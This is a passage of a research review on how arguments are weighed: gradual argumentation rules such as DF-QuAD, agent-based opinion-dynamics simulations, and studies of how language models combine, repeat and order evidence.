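People's judgements seem to agree with CF2. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) describes an experiment on how people judge arguments in complicated frameworks, and recommends that researchers interested in human judgement pay more attention to CF2 and similar rules. It also notes a drawback, which is that when arguments have premises and conclusions, such rules can let someone accept the premises of a deductive argument without its conclusion. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, propose a related rule that is the first to satisfy both of two further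 principles, and cite the experiment in its support.

Müller and colleagues question the opposite requirement, that a reasoner accept every argument that *is* defended. Suppose Alex says that a violin is a Stradivarius, and nobody contradicts him. A complete set must include this argument, along with the further argument that the violin is expensive because it is a Stradivarius. But you may suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins. Müller and colleagues think such a doubt can be enough to withhold acceptance, even though it isn't a counterargument.

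They still limit what a person may reject. On their weaker standard, someone who accepts all the premises of an argument must accept the argument, unless it is undefended or they accept information that undercuts it. Suppose a newspaper reports that Clara says Anne-Sophie owns the violin, while Diego says that Hilary owns it. The weaker standard lets you accept that Clara said so and suspend judgement about who owns the violin. Their stronger standard does not, because it makes no exception for undefended arguments.

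Neither standard includes a rule for when doubt is justified. Someone who accepts nothing satisfies both, so a stubborn juror can reject every argument without violating either. Adopting the weaker standard also makes no difference to people who accept as much as they consistently can. Müller and colleagues prove that the largest sets it allows are exactly the largest admissible sets.

### Adding strengths to the network

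A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* extends Dung's framework of attacks by adding support between arguments and a strength for each argument. Each argument has a starting strength, usually between 0 and 1, which represents how good it seems before anyone considers its supporters and attackers. An evaluation rule then calculates its final strength.

*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes such rules as having two steps. *Aggregation* combines the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers, and *influence* uses the result to raise or lower the argument's starting strength. If the network has no loops, the program begins with arguments that have no supporters or attackers and follows the arrows from there.

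DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016, is one of the best-known rules. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out in full. To aggregate strengths *x*₁ to *x*ₖ on one side, the program calculates

*F* = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) … (1 − *x*ₖ)

with *F* = 0 if that side is empty. Call the result *v*⁺ for the supporters and *v*⁻ for the attackers. The final strength is then

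- start + (1 − start) × (*v*⁺ − *v*⁻), if *v*⁺ is at least as large as *v*⁻;
- start − start × (*v*⁻ − *v*⁺), if *v*⁻ is larger.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has three supporters at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.8. The supporters have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. This exceeds the attacker's strength by 0.075, so the claim moves 7.5 per cent of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at about 0.54. If only the strongest supporter counted, the attacker would be stronger by 0.3 and the claim would fall to 0.35.

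Each additional supporter adds less than the one before. A fourth supporter at 0.5 raises the combined support from 0.875 to 0.9375, whereas it would raise a plain sum from 1.5 to 2.0. The 1986 expert system that Walton described used the same formula.

If each supporter's number were the probability that it establishes the claim by itself, and the supporters were independent, *F* would be the probability that at least one of them establishes it. The rule therefore suits three independent witnesses better than three newspapers repeating the same witness. Adding the witness to the graph as a common supporter of the newspapers does not fix this, because DF-QuAD still combines the newspapers as if they were independent. A Bayesian network would take the common source into account.

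An attack on an attacker now has a graded effect. If an argument of strength 0.5 attacks the attacker in the example, the attacker falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the claim rises to about 0.74. An agent who had never heard the attacking argument would have no reason to change their view of the claim, because the new argument would not connect to it. This avoids the problem that Singer and colleagues' model has with discredited witnesses.

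In the five-reasons case, DF-QuAD has the weakness that the unit of weight decides which side wins. DF-QuAD only takes numbers between 0 and 1, so the weights have to be rescaled. Dividing them by 4 gives the reasons for P a combined strength of 0.891 against 0.875 for E, and P ends slightly above its starting strength of 0.5. Dividing by 3.5 gives 0.933 against 1, and P ends below 0.5. Under plain addition, the unit doesn't affect which side wins.

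Two other rules add up strengths directly. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) gives the formula for the *quadratic energy* rule, which subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters'. If the difference *t* is positive, the claim's strength moves a fraction *t*²/(1 + *t*²) of the way to 1, and if it is negative, the strength moves that fraction of the way to 0. The *Euler-based* rule starts from the same difference but uses an exponential function.

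| Case | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0.5, three supporters at 0.5, attacker at 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| The same with a fourth supporter at 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Start 0.9, one attacker at 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The last row agrees with the comparison in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026). Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker close to 1 reduces an argument's strength to almost 0, wherever it started, while the Euler-based rule barely changes arguments that start near 0 or 1.

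Programmers can also mix the steps. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system for organizing arguments from language models, lists three ways to aggregate: a sum, a product like DF-QuAD's, and the strongest supporter minus the strongest attacker. Programmers can therefore choose a side in Pollock's disagreement with his critics about accrual by changing a setting.

### Where starting strengths come from

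The starting strengths can matter as much as the rule. A survey of argumentation on social media in the *Journal of Applied Logics* describes a system in which an argument's starting strength is roughly its share of favourable votes, so 30 votes for and 10 against give about 0.75. Attacks can lower an argument's strength, but nothing can raise it above this starting value.

Setting an argument's starting strength by vote probably counts some objections twice. If people vote against an argument because they have read a good reply to it, the reply lowers the argument's starting strength through their votes and then lowers its final strength as an attacker.

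*Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) applies gradual rules to ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. It calls the choice of starting strengths underexplored and points out that earlier work mostly used small networks built by hand.

### Principles for choosing a rule

Because there are so many rules, researchers have tried to say what any good rule should do. Pietro Baroni, Rago and Francesca Toni reduced a large number of proposals to two ideas, each with a strict and a less strict version. According to the survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, they checked 19 existing approaches against these ideas.

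*Balance* requires that any difference between an argument's starting and final strength correspond to an imbalance between its supporters and attackers. If the two sides are equally strong, the argument keeps its starting strength. *Monotonicity* requires that a higher starting strength, stronger supporters or weaker attackers never make the argument weaker. *Strict monotonicity* requires that they make it stronger.

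DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity but not strict monotonicity. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter and one attacker, both of strength 1. Adding two more attackers of strength 0.9 each changes nothing, because the combined attack is already at its maximum. Under the quadratic energy rule, the same two attackers lower the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.12.

Averages do not satisfy even ordinary monotonicity. Under the formula for Proietti and Chiarella's averaging measure, an argument with one supporter of strength 1 has a strength of 1, and adding another supporter of strength 0.1 lowers it to 0.775, although they describe the measure as strictly monotonic.

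Monotonicity conflicts with Prakken's principle that a combination of reasons can be weaker than the reasons in it. Suppose heat alone raises the case for staying at home to 0.8. If rain also supports staying at home, monotonicity requires that heat and rain together give at least 0.8, even for a runner who minds the two together less than either alone.

Balance rules out a more extreme case, in which two reasons each support a claim but together refute it. For example, John's coming to a party and Bill's coming each support the claim that exactly one of them will be there, but if both come, the claim is false. Since nothing in the network attacks the claim, under balance its strength can't fall below its starting value.

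A modeller can satisfy both principles by adding an argument that both men are coming, and having it attack the claim and the two separate arguments. But this works only because the modeller already knew how the reasons interact and built that into the network.

*Smoothness* limits how much a small change in the network can affect the result. A rule is ℓ-smooth if its output never changes by more than ℓ times the size of the change in the network. The survey recommends a low limit for product ratings, where a single user shouldn't be able to overturn the result, and a higher one for sites with few users, where people want to see that their contributions matter. Smoothness is less attractive for a jury, since one new fact can rightly destroy a case.

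### Does the shape of a debate matter?

Proietti and Chiarella added networks of arguments to Mäs and Flache's counting model. They arranged 20 pro and 20 con arguments in three different networks. In the first, every argument bears directly on the topic. In the second, ten of the pro arguments attack con arguments instead, and in the third, all 20 pro arguments do. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who knew all 40 arguments would have an opinion of 0.5 in the first network, 0.625 in the second and 0.75 in the third.

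Twenty agents, each remembering four arguments, exchanged them under very strong homophily. They ended in a split in 424, 433 and 415 of the 500 runs on each of the three networks. The pro camp averaged 9.98, 10.33 and 10.40 agents, respectively. Proietti and Chiarella conclude that the network's shape had no significant effect.

The agents' small memories may explain this. In the third network, an agent that remembers two random pro and two random con arguments has only about a one in five chance of knowing both a con argument and the pro argument that attacks it. If it doesn't know such a pair, the program counts the pro argument as direct support for the topic, so the agent's opinion is the same as in the first network. The test would be more informative if agents remembered more arguments, or if a reply to an unknown objection had no effect.

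Whether the randomly picked agent speaks or listens mattered much more. In the original model it listens, and when Proietti and Chiarella made it the speaker instead, splits became far less common.

### Arguments about meat

In *Introducing the Argumentation Framework within Agent-Based Models to Better Simulate Agents' Cognition*, Taillandier, Salliou and Thomopoulos (2021) built their network from 145 arguments about vegetarian diets, which they collected from newspapers, scientific papers, blogs and other sources. They classified each argument as pro or con and by topic, such as health, ethics or the environment. They also surveyed 1,714 French people, 40 per cent of whom would ideally eat less meat than they did.

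The researchers decided for themselves which arguments attack which. For example, they counted "vegans have vitamin B12 deficiency" as an attack on "a vegan diet is healthy". They did not check whether the attacks were sound, so an attack in the network is only a possible objection.

Each agent assigns every topic an importance between 0 and 1, and an argument is stronger for an agent who cares more about its topic. If two arguments attack each other, the weaker one's attack doesn't count. The value of a set of arguments is the average of +1 for each pro and −1 for each con, weighted by strength. For example, if an agent assigns 0.8 to health and 0.4 to ethics, one health argument against a diet and one ethical argument for it have a combined value of (0.4 − 0.8)/1.2 = −0.33. For an agent with those two importances swapped, the value would be +0.33.

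In the simulations, introducing attacks and limiting the number of arguments an agent could use both strongly affected opinions. The effect of a new argument depended on how many agents received it and what kind of agents they were. Taillandier and colleagues also report that the model seems consistent with how eating habits changed during past food crises. That is a looser test than Banisch and Shamon's comparison with survey data.

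### Debates bound by logic

Betz's earlier work does not use strengths. His 2009 theory of dialectical structures treats arguments as deductive inferences from premises to conclusions. One argument supports another if its conclusion is one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion denies one of them. Betz's 2013 book *Debate Dynamics* used the theory to simulate how debates affect agreement and whether they lead people to true beliefs.

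In *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, Kopecky (2022) adapted these simulations to study polarization. Each of 50 agents judges 20 sentences true or false. If an agent accepts the premises of any argument put forward so far, it must also accept the conclusion. For example, if someone argues that *p* and *q* imply not-*r*, an agent that believes *p*, *q* and *r* has to change its mind about one of them, but an agent that believes *r* and rejects *p* can keep its beliefs. Agents that must change adopt the nearest combination of beliefs that satisfies all the arguments.

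In each round, a randomly chosen speaker constructs an argument with a randomly chosen listener in mind. Kopecky compared four ways of doing this, with 1,000 runs each, and a fifth set of runs mixed them. The last column shows how much further agents were from members of other groups than from members of their own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Premises accepted by | Conclusion | Mean divergence |
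|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Speaker | Listener rejects it | 0.41 |
| Fortify | Speaker | Speaker accepts it | 0.39 |
| Undercut | Listener | Listener rejects it | 0.31 |
| Convert | Listener | Speaker accepts it | 0.29 |

("Undercut" here means showing that a listener's beliefs conflict, not attacking the link between a reason and its conclusion.)

Arguing from the listener's premises produced less polarization, even when the aim was to show that the listener was wrong. This is probably because a listener who rejects an argument's premises doesn't have to change anything in response. When Kopecky started with two completely opposed groups, the undercut and convert strategies brought them closer, while the attack and fortify strategies left them about as far apart as before.

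Polarization was moderate, and few runs ended with two clearly separate camps. Each run stopped once the arguments left 16 or fewer of the roughly one million possible combinations. In Kopecky's 2023 version, with 12 agents who could also suspend judgement, some debates continued until only one combination was left, so everyone had to agree. In the same version, the fortify strategy drove groups that began with 80 per cent agreement about as far apart as any group in the study.

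The agents cannot dispute an inference. Speakers choose premises and conclusions to suit their strategy, and the program accepts any argument that leaves at least one combination of beliefs possible. Everybody must then treat the argument as valid. A real juror who heard that the defendant killed the victim because he owned a knife and was in town could accept both premises and reject the inference. Kopecky's finding about shared premises may well hold for people, but the model makes arguments from shared premises harder to resist than they are in a jury room.

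Logical connections also cause trouble when a group votes. Suppose everyone accepts that *p* and *q* together imply *r*. One member believes all three sentences, another believes only *p*, and a third believes only *q*. Each member's beliefs are consistent, but the majority accepts *p* and *q* and rejects *r*. *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky 2025) reports simulations run with Betz in which such inconsistent majorities became more likely as the diversity of opinion grew, but not as polarization grew. This makes sense because in a group of two uniform camps, the larger camp wins every vote and its beliefs are consistent.

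### Do people judge arguments this way?

Experiments partly support Dung's idea of defence. In work published in 2010, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues showed people an argument, then an argument attacking it, then one attacking the attacker. The defence made the original argument more acceptable again, but people still rated it lower than when it appeared alone. Dung's framework predicts a full recovery, while a gradual rule can predict a partial one. Under DF-QuAD, for example, an argument that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.68 if its attacker starts at 0.8 and the defender has strength 0.7.

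*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (2022) tested four principles on 96 people:

- *Anonymity*: an argument's strength depends on its place in the network, not on its name.
- *Independence*: arguments with no connection to it make no difference.
- *Void precedence*: an argument that nothing attacks is stronger than one that something does.
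- *Maximality*: an argument that nothing attacks keeps its full starting strength.

Half of the experiment used text alone, and the other half added a diagram of the attacks. People followed the principles more often when they saw the diagram.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (Teovanović, Vesic and Yun, 2026) reports two studies, one on these four principles and one that added others, including a simple form of reinstatement. The benefit of diagrams partly replicated but did not extend to the new principles. People without a diagram did better if they drew one themselves, and a short tutorial on argumentation theory improved performance on several principles.

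The tutorial may have helped people see what follows from standards they already accept, or it may have taught them the answers the experimenters wanted. Asking people afterwards whether they thought their original answers were mistaken would help distinguish these explanations.

None of the four principles concerns how several supporting arguments combine. People could satisfy all four while adding strengths, multiplying as in DF-QuAD, or counting only the strongest argument, so these experiments offer little help in choosing between those rules.

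## Letting a language model judge the arguments

A modeller who doesn't want to choose any of these rules can let a language model, a program trained to predict text, judge the arguments. Betz tried this in 2021. The agents in his simulation exchange English sentences instead of numbers, and a language model works out each agent's opinion from the sentences in that agent's memory. Betz argues that the modeller then needn't decide whether reasons add up, or settle the other contested questions, because the language model "comes with an implicit semantics of argument". In the first version of the paper, he suggested that such simulations may turn out to be neutral ground and a common point of reference for rival theories, but in the published version he weakened this to neutral ground "or at least" a common point of reference.

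### From posts to an opinion

Each agent remembers up to eight posts of fewer than 70 words. To find the agent's opinion on legalizing drugs, the program joins these posts and adds the sentence "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here", followed by a few words that introduce a conclusion. It then measures how well GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts claims for and against legalization as continuations of this text.

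GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. A claim's *perplexity* measures how badly GPT-2 predicts it. For a claim of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If every word has a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. The program averages the perplexities of the pro claims, does the same for the con claims, and calculates

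opinion = con perplexity / (pro perplexity + con perplexity)

The opinion lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more support for legalization. If the pro perplexity is 20 and the con perplexity is 30, the opinion is 30/(20 + 30) = 0.6.

This number is not a degree of belief. Perplexity is an average per word, so if both claims have five words, like "All drugs should be legal", these perplexities make the whole pro claim 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as probable as the con claim. If these were the only possible continuations, the pro claim would have a probability of 0.88. That would still be only the probability that someone *writes* the claim after these posts, which may have little to do with how well the posts support it.

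### A debate about legalizing drugs

Betz took 660 posts from the debating website Kialo, 442 of which favoured legalization. He added an explicit conclusion to half of them, such as that legalization is a pretty good idea. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 150 steps. In every step, agents forgot one or two posts and took new ones from other agents by one of four rules:

- *Random*: the agent takes posts from anyone.
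- *Bounded confidence*: it takes posts only from agents whose opinions are within 0.04 of its own.
- *Confirmation bias*: it draws posts at random, and if any of them fails to support its opinion, it draws as many again and keeps the most supportive. This stands in for Singer and colleagues' coherence-minded forgetting.
- *Homophily*: it takes posts from one agent, usually one with a similar opinion, as in Mäs and Flache's model. An agent with the same opinion is about 200 times as likely to be chosen as one whose opinion differs by 0.1.

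The agents also came in three types. *Listeners* only passed on existing posts. In each step, the other two types also had a one in five chance of writing a new post, which GPT-2 generated from the posts they remembered. *Narrow* writers kept to the most probable words, while *creative* writers often used improbable ones. Betz ran each of the 12 combinations 150 times.

The table shows how far opinions had clustered by the end. A cluster is a group of agents whose opinions stay close together for three steps in a row. Full consensus means one cluster contains more than 90 per cent of the agents.

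| Agents | Share of agents in clusters | Clusters per run | Runs with full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners, random | 6% | about 0.3 | none |
| Listeners, homophily | over 70% | 1.65 | some |
| Creative writers, any rule | 30–60% | 1.5–2 | under 2% |
| Narrow writers, any rule | over 90% | about 1 | over 70% |

Betz concludes that listeners reproduced the polarization found in the older models. This is right for homophily, where a substantial share of runs ended in two camps. The match is much weaker for confirmation bias. Very few of those runs ended in two camps, and listeners disagreed less overall than under any other rule, whereas Singer and colleagues' coherence-minded groups almost always split. Betz notes that opinions were still changing at step 150, so the runs may have been too short.

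Once agents wrote their own posts, their style of writing mattered far more than how they chose what to read. Betz suggests a feedback loop in which agents write posts that fit what they remember, others adopt these posts, and everyone's memories become more alike. Creative writers interrupt the loop with unexpected posts. Models with a fixed stock of reasons can't represent this process, which is a limitation because people in debates do invent arguments. But all the agents ran on the same copy of GPT-2, and a language model that sticks to its most probable words tends to produce similar text. The consensus among narrow writers may therefore reflect how GPT-2 works more than how unimaginative people debate.

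These are results from 2021 on a single topic, with a model far weaker than today's.

### Is the judge neutral?

Berker points out that some function must lead from reasons to verdicts, whether or not anyone can write it down. This also applies to GPT-2, which always assigns the same probabilities to the claims when given the same posts in the same order. Betz's simulation therefore has a rule for combining reasons, although nobody chose it or knows what it is.

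Betz's design of the program also influenced the rule. The added sentence about agreeing with one's peers makes GPT-2 continue a text by someone who goes along with the posts, whatever their quality. GPT-2 can also copy the posts' explicit conclusions. An agent with six posts for legalization might get a high score because the posts contain good reasons, or just because several of them end by endorsing legalization.

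In a sample run that Betz describes, one agent's opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.49 in two steps. At first, six of its eight posts favoured legalization and none opposed it. By the end, on Betz's reading, three were in favour and four against. Scoring each post as +1, 0 or −1 and averaging would give a larger fall, from 0.88 to 0.44 on the same scale. Betz attributes part of the change to the order of the posts, because the four opposing ones came last.

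One of those four posts states that most federal prisoners are serving time for nonviolent drug crimes. Many readers would take this as a reason *for* legalization. Betz calls it ambivalent and thinks it counted against legalization here because it followed a post predicting violent crime. That explanation would fit a holism like Dancy's, on which a reason can change sides with its context. But GPT-2 might also have associated prisons and crime with the case against drugs without any sensible inference, and the opinion score can't show which explanation is right.

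### Repeating and dividing the evidence

Researchers can still learn a lot about a language model's implicit rule by changing the evidence and seeing how its answer changes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. Every model changed its answer more often after reading paraphrases. For a Gemini 2.5 model, the rates were 76 per cent with paraphrases and 64 per cent with distinct documents, and for Llama 3.1 70B they were 70 and 63 per cent.

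No rule that discounts repetition predicts this, and even a plain count predicts only that paraphrases will do as well as distinct documents, not better. The quality of the writing may explain some of the difference, because a language model wrote the paraphrases while the distinct documents were extracts from web pages. When Llama 3.1 70B started with one document on each side, repetition had less effect and distinct documents did comparatively better.

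Like a count of arguments, some language models' answers depend on how the evidence is divided. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Dividing the text into four records raised the probability of the answer the text supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four records from different sources into one lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

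Four records have more headings and labels than one, which might itself make a difference. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same headings and total length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but was always in the same direction. In another test, though, which used reviews of fictional products, dividing a single source into four records helped its side with three models and hurt it with the fourth.

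Longer evidence was usually more persuasive too. Extending a record from 40 to 160 words with further passages from the same source added 3 to 30 points. Those passages contained new information, though, so this doesn't show that length alone makes evidence more persuasive.

### Order and weak arguments

Language models' answers often depend on the order of the reasons, unlike sums, means, minimums, maximums and Bayes' rule for the same body of evidence. In the product test with one small Qwen model, dividing evidence from four independent sources into four records helped the side it supported by 41 points, but hurt that side by 50 points when the evidence was in reverse order. Naphade found a much smaller effect with Llama 3.1 70B, which was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first. In Betz's example the last posts seemed to matter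 most, so the direction of the effect may also differ between models.

To find out how a language model treats weak arguments, one could add a weak argument to a strong one for the same side. The model's confidence in that side should rise if it adds the arguments' strengths, stay the same if it uses only the strongest argument, and fall if it takes a plain average. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied language models as judges in legal disputes, provides indirect evidence. It reports that the number of arguments an advocate made had a small but significant effect on success with 12 of 20 judge models. Addition could explain this, but so could the strongest-argument rule, because an advocate who makes more arguments has a better chance of including a very good one.

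Some models may not recognize which arguments are weak. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier research with people had classified as strong or weak. For arguments about the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the expected ratings.

Language models have also had trouble with arguments that attack each other. On Dung's account, the first argument in a chain of attacks stands if the chain has an odd number of arguments and falls if it has an even number. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), most models did better on odd-numbered chains because they tended to answer "yes" whether or not the first argument stood. As chains grew longer, several models did no better than guessing. The test used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o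 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Asking a model how it reached its verdict is unreliable. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, and measured each document's influence by how much the answer changed when that document was removed. The model named the most influential document for only 26 per cent of questions.

### How much the starting opinion counts

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models revise an answer when a user or a tool suggests another. Their formula uses the logarithm of the odds between two possible answers:

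new log-odds = *w* × old log-odds + effect of the suggestion

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1, so that the starting opinion keeps its full weight. On arithmetic problems, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. If a model initially favours one answer over another by 9 to 1 and *w* = 0.4, its starting opinion contributes odds of only about 2.4 to 1 once a suggestion arrives.

This resembles Anderson's weighted average, in which the initial impression counts for less as more information comes in. Averaging would also explain why Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But the order of the evidence also mattered, which an average explains only if its weights depend on position. In some tasks, models also adopted suggestions that they had correctly judged to be wrong when asked about them separately.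 A model's judgment of an argument may therefore be a poor predictor of how much the argument will influence it.

### Models that can do the calculation

Two recent models give answers very close to those from Bayes' rule when the prompt states all the necessary probabilities. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave the models such prompts, describing two sources that each issued three reports on whether something was true. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The reports from one source could be independent, partly dependent or exact copies.

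When all three reports from one source support the claim, its probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.86 if the reports are independent, but only to 0.65 if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without extended reasoning, gave three copies about 2.9 times the weight of one report, almost as if they were independent. GPT-6 Luna, which also ran without extended reasoning, instead gave answers that were too close to the starting probability.

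So the rule a simulation uses can depend on which language model the researcher picks. Suppose A, B and C in the five-reasons case are newspapers repeating one witness. Opus or Sol, given the exact probabilities, should calculate a total of 1.0 against P. A judge that weighted copies as Haiku did would give the three newspapers a combined strength of about 5.8 instead of 2.0, and calculate a total of 2.8 in favour of P.

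The wording of the prompt can change the rule as well. Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This instruction was bad advice when the reports were independent, but Opus and Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their answers were typically off by about 0.2. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. A modeller who writes such an instruction is choosing a rule for combining reasons, as they would be if they programmed a formula.

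Real debates rarely come with exact probabilities. When the prompt gave the numbers, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. When it described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. They could hardly have done much better, since the prompt left out figures needed for the calculation. But jurors face the same problem, since they may suspect that two witnesses have talked to each other without knowing how much it matters.

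### Debates between language models

Recent simulations often use language models both to make arguments and to judge them. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents discussed whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its view and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument.

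The language model decides only whether an argument succeeds. The program then moves the listener by exactly one point for each successful argument, however good it is, so this part of the judging resembles a count of pro and con arguments. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) uses a similar scheme.

The groups almost always came to agree with the statement they were discussing, whether it was that the ship is the same or that it's different. No sensible way of combining reasons could produce both results, since a reason for one statement is a reason against the other. Cau and colleagues blame the models' agreeableness. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) instead summarizes their work as showing a lopsided tendency to accept some opinions and reject others. Either way, the consensus is poor evidence about the arguments. The models were also small (Mistral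 7B and Llama 3 8B).

To separate such biases from the effects of discussion, *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) pairs two agents with various starting opinions and uses both a statement and its negation on each of twelve topics. Without such a check, researchers can easily mistake the model's biases for the result of a debate.

Other work tests whether groups of language models follow classical rules for averaging opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions with their own starting opinion, so no opinion can leave the group's starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) finds that some families of language models stay within this range, but that in others, confidence in the correct answer moved outside it. NormAN's Bayesian agents can also leave the starting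 range, by pooling their evidence. But these language models behaved as if something other than their stated starting opinion were influencing them, possibly knowledge from their training.

The size of a discussion can also affect opinions. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026), larger meetings moved opinions towards the initial majority by 1.7 percentage points on average, even though each pair of agents had the same amount of contact. A model that only added up the influence of each pair would predict no difference.

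Betz proposed testing whether people combine reasons in the way his agents do. *DEBATE* (2025) provides data for a similar comparison by matching groups of role-playing language models with human discussions and recording both public and private opinions. One obstacle is clear from the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026). A language model that overcame it could be a useful description of how people judge arguments, but it wouldn't settle how they *should* judge them, since it would presumably also imitate their mistakes.
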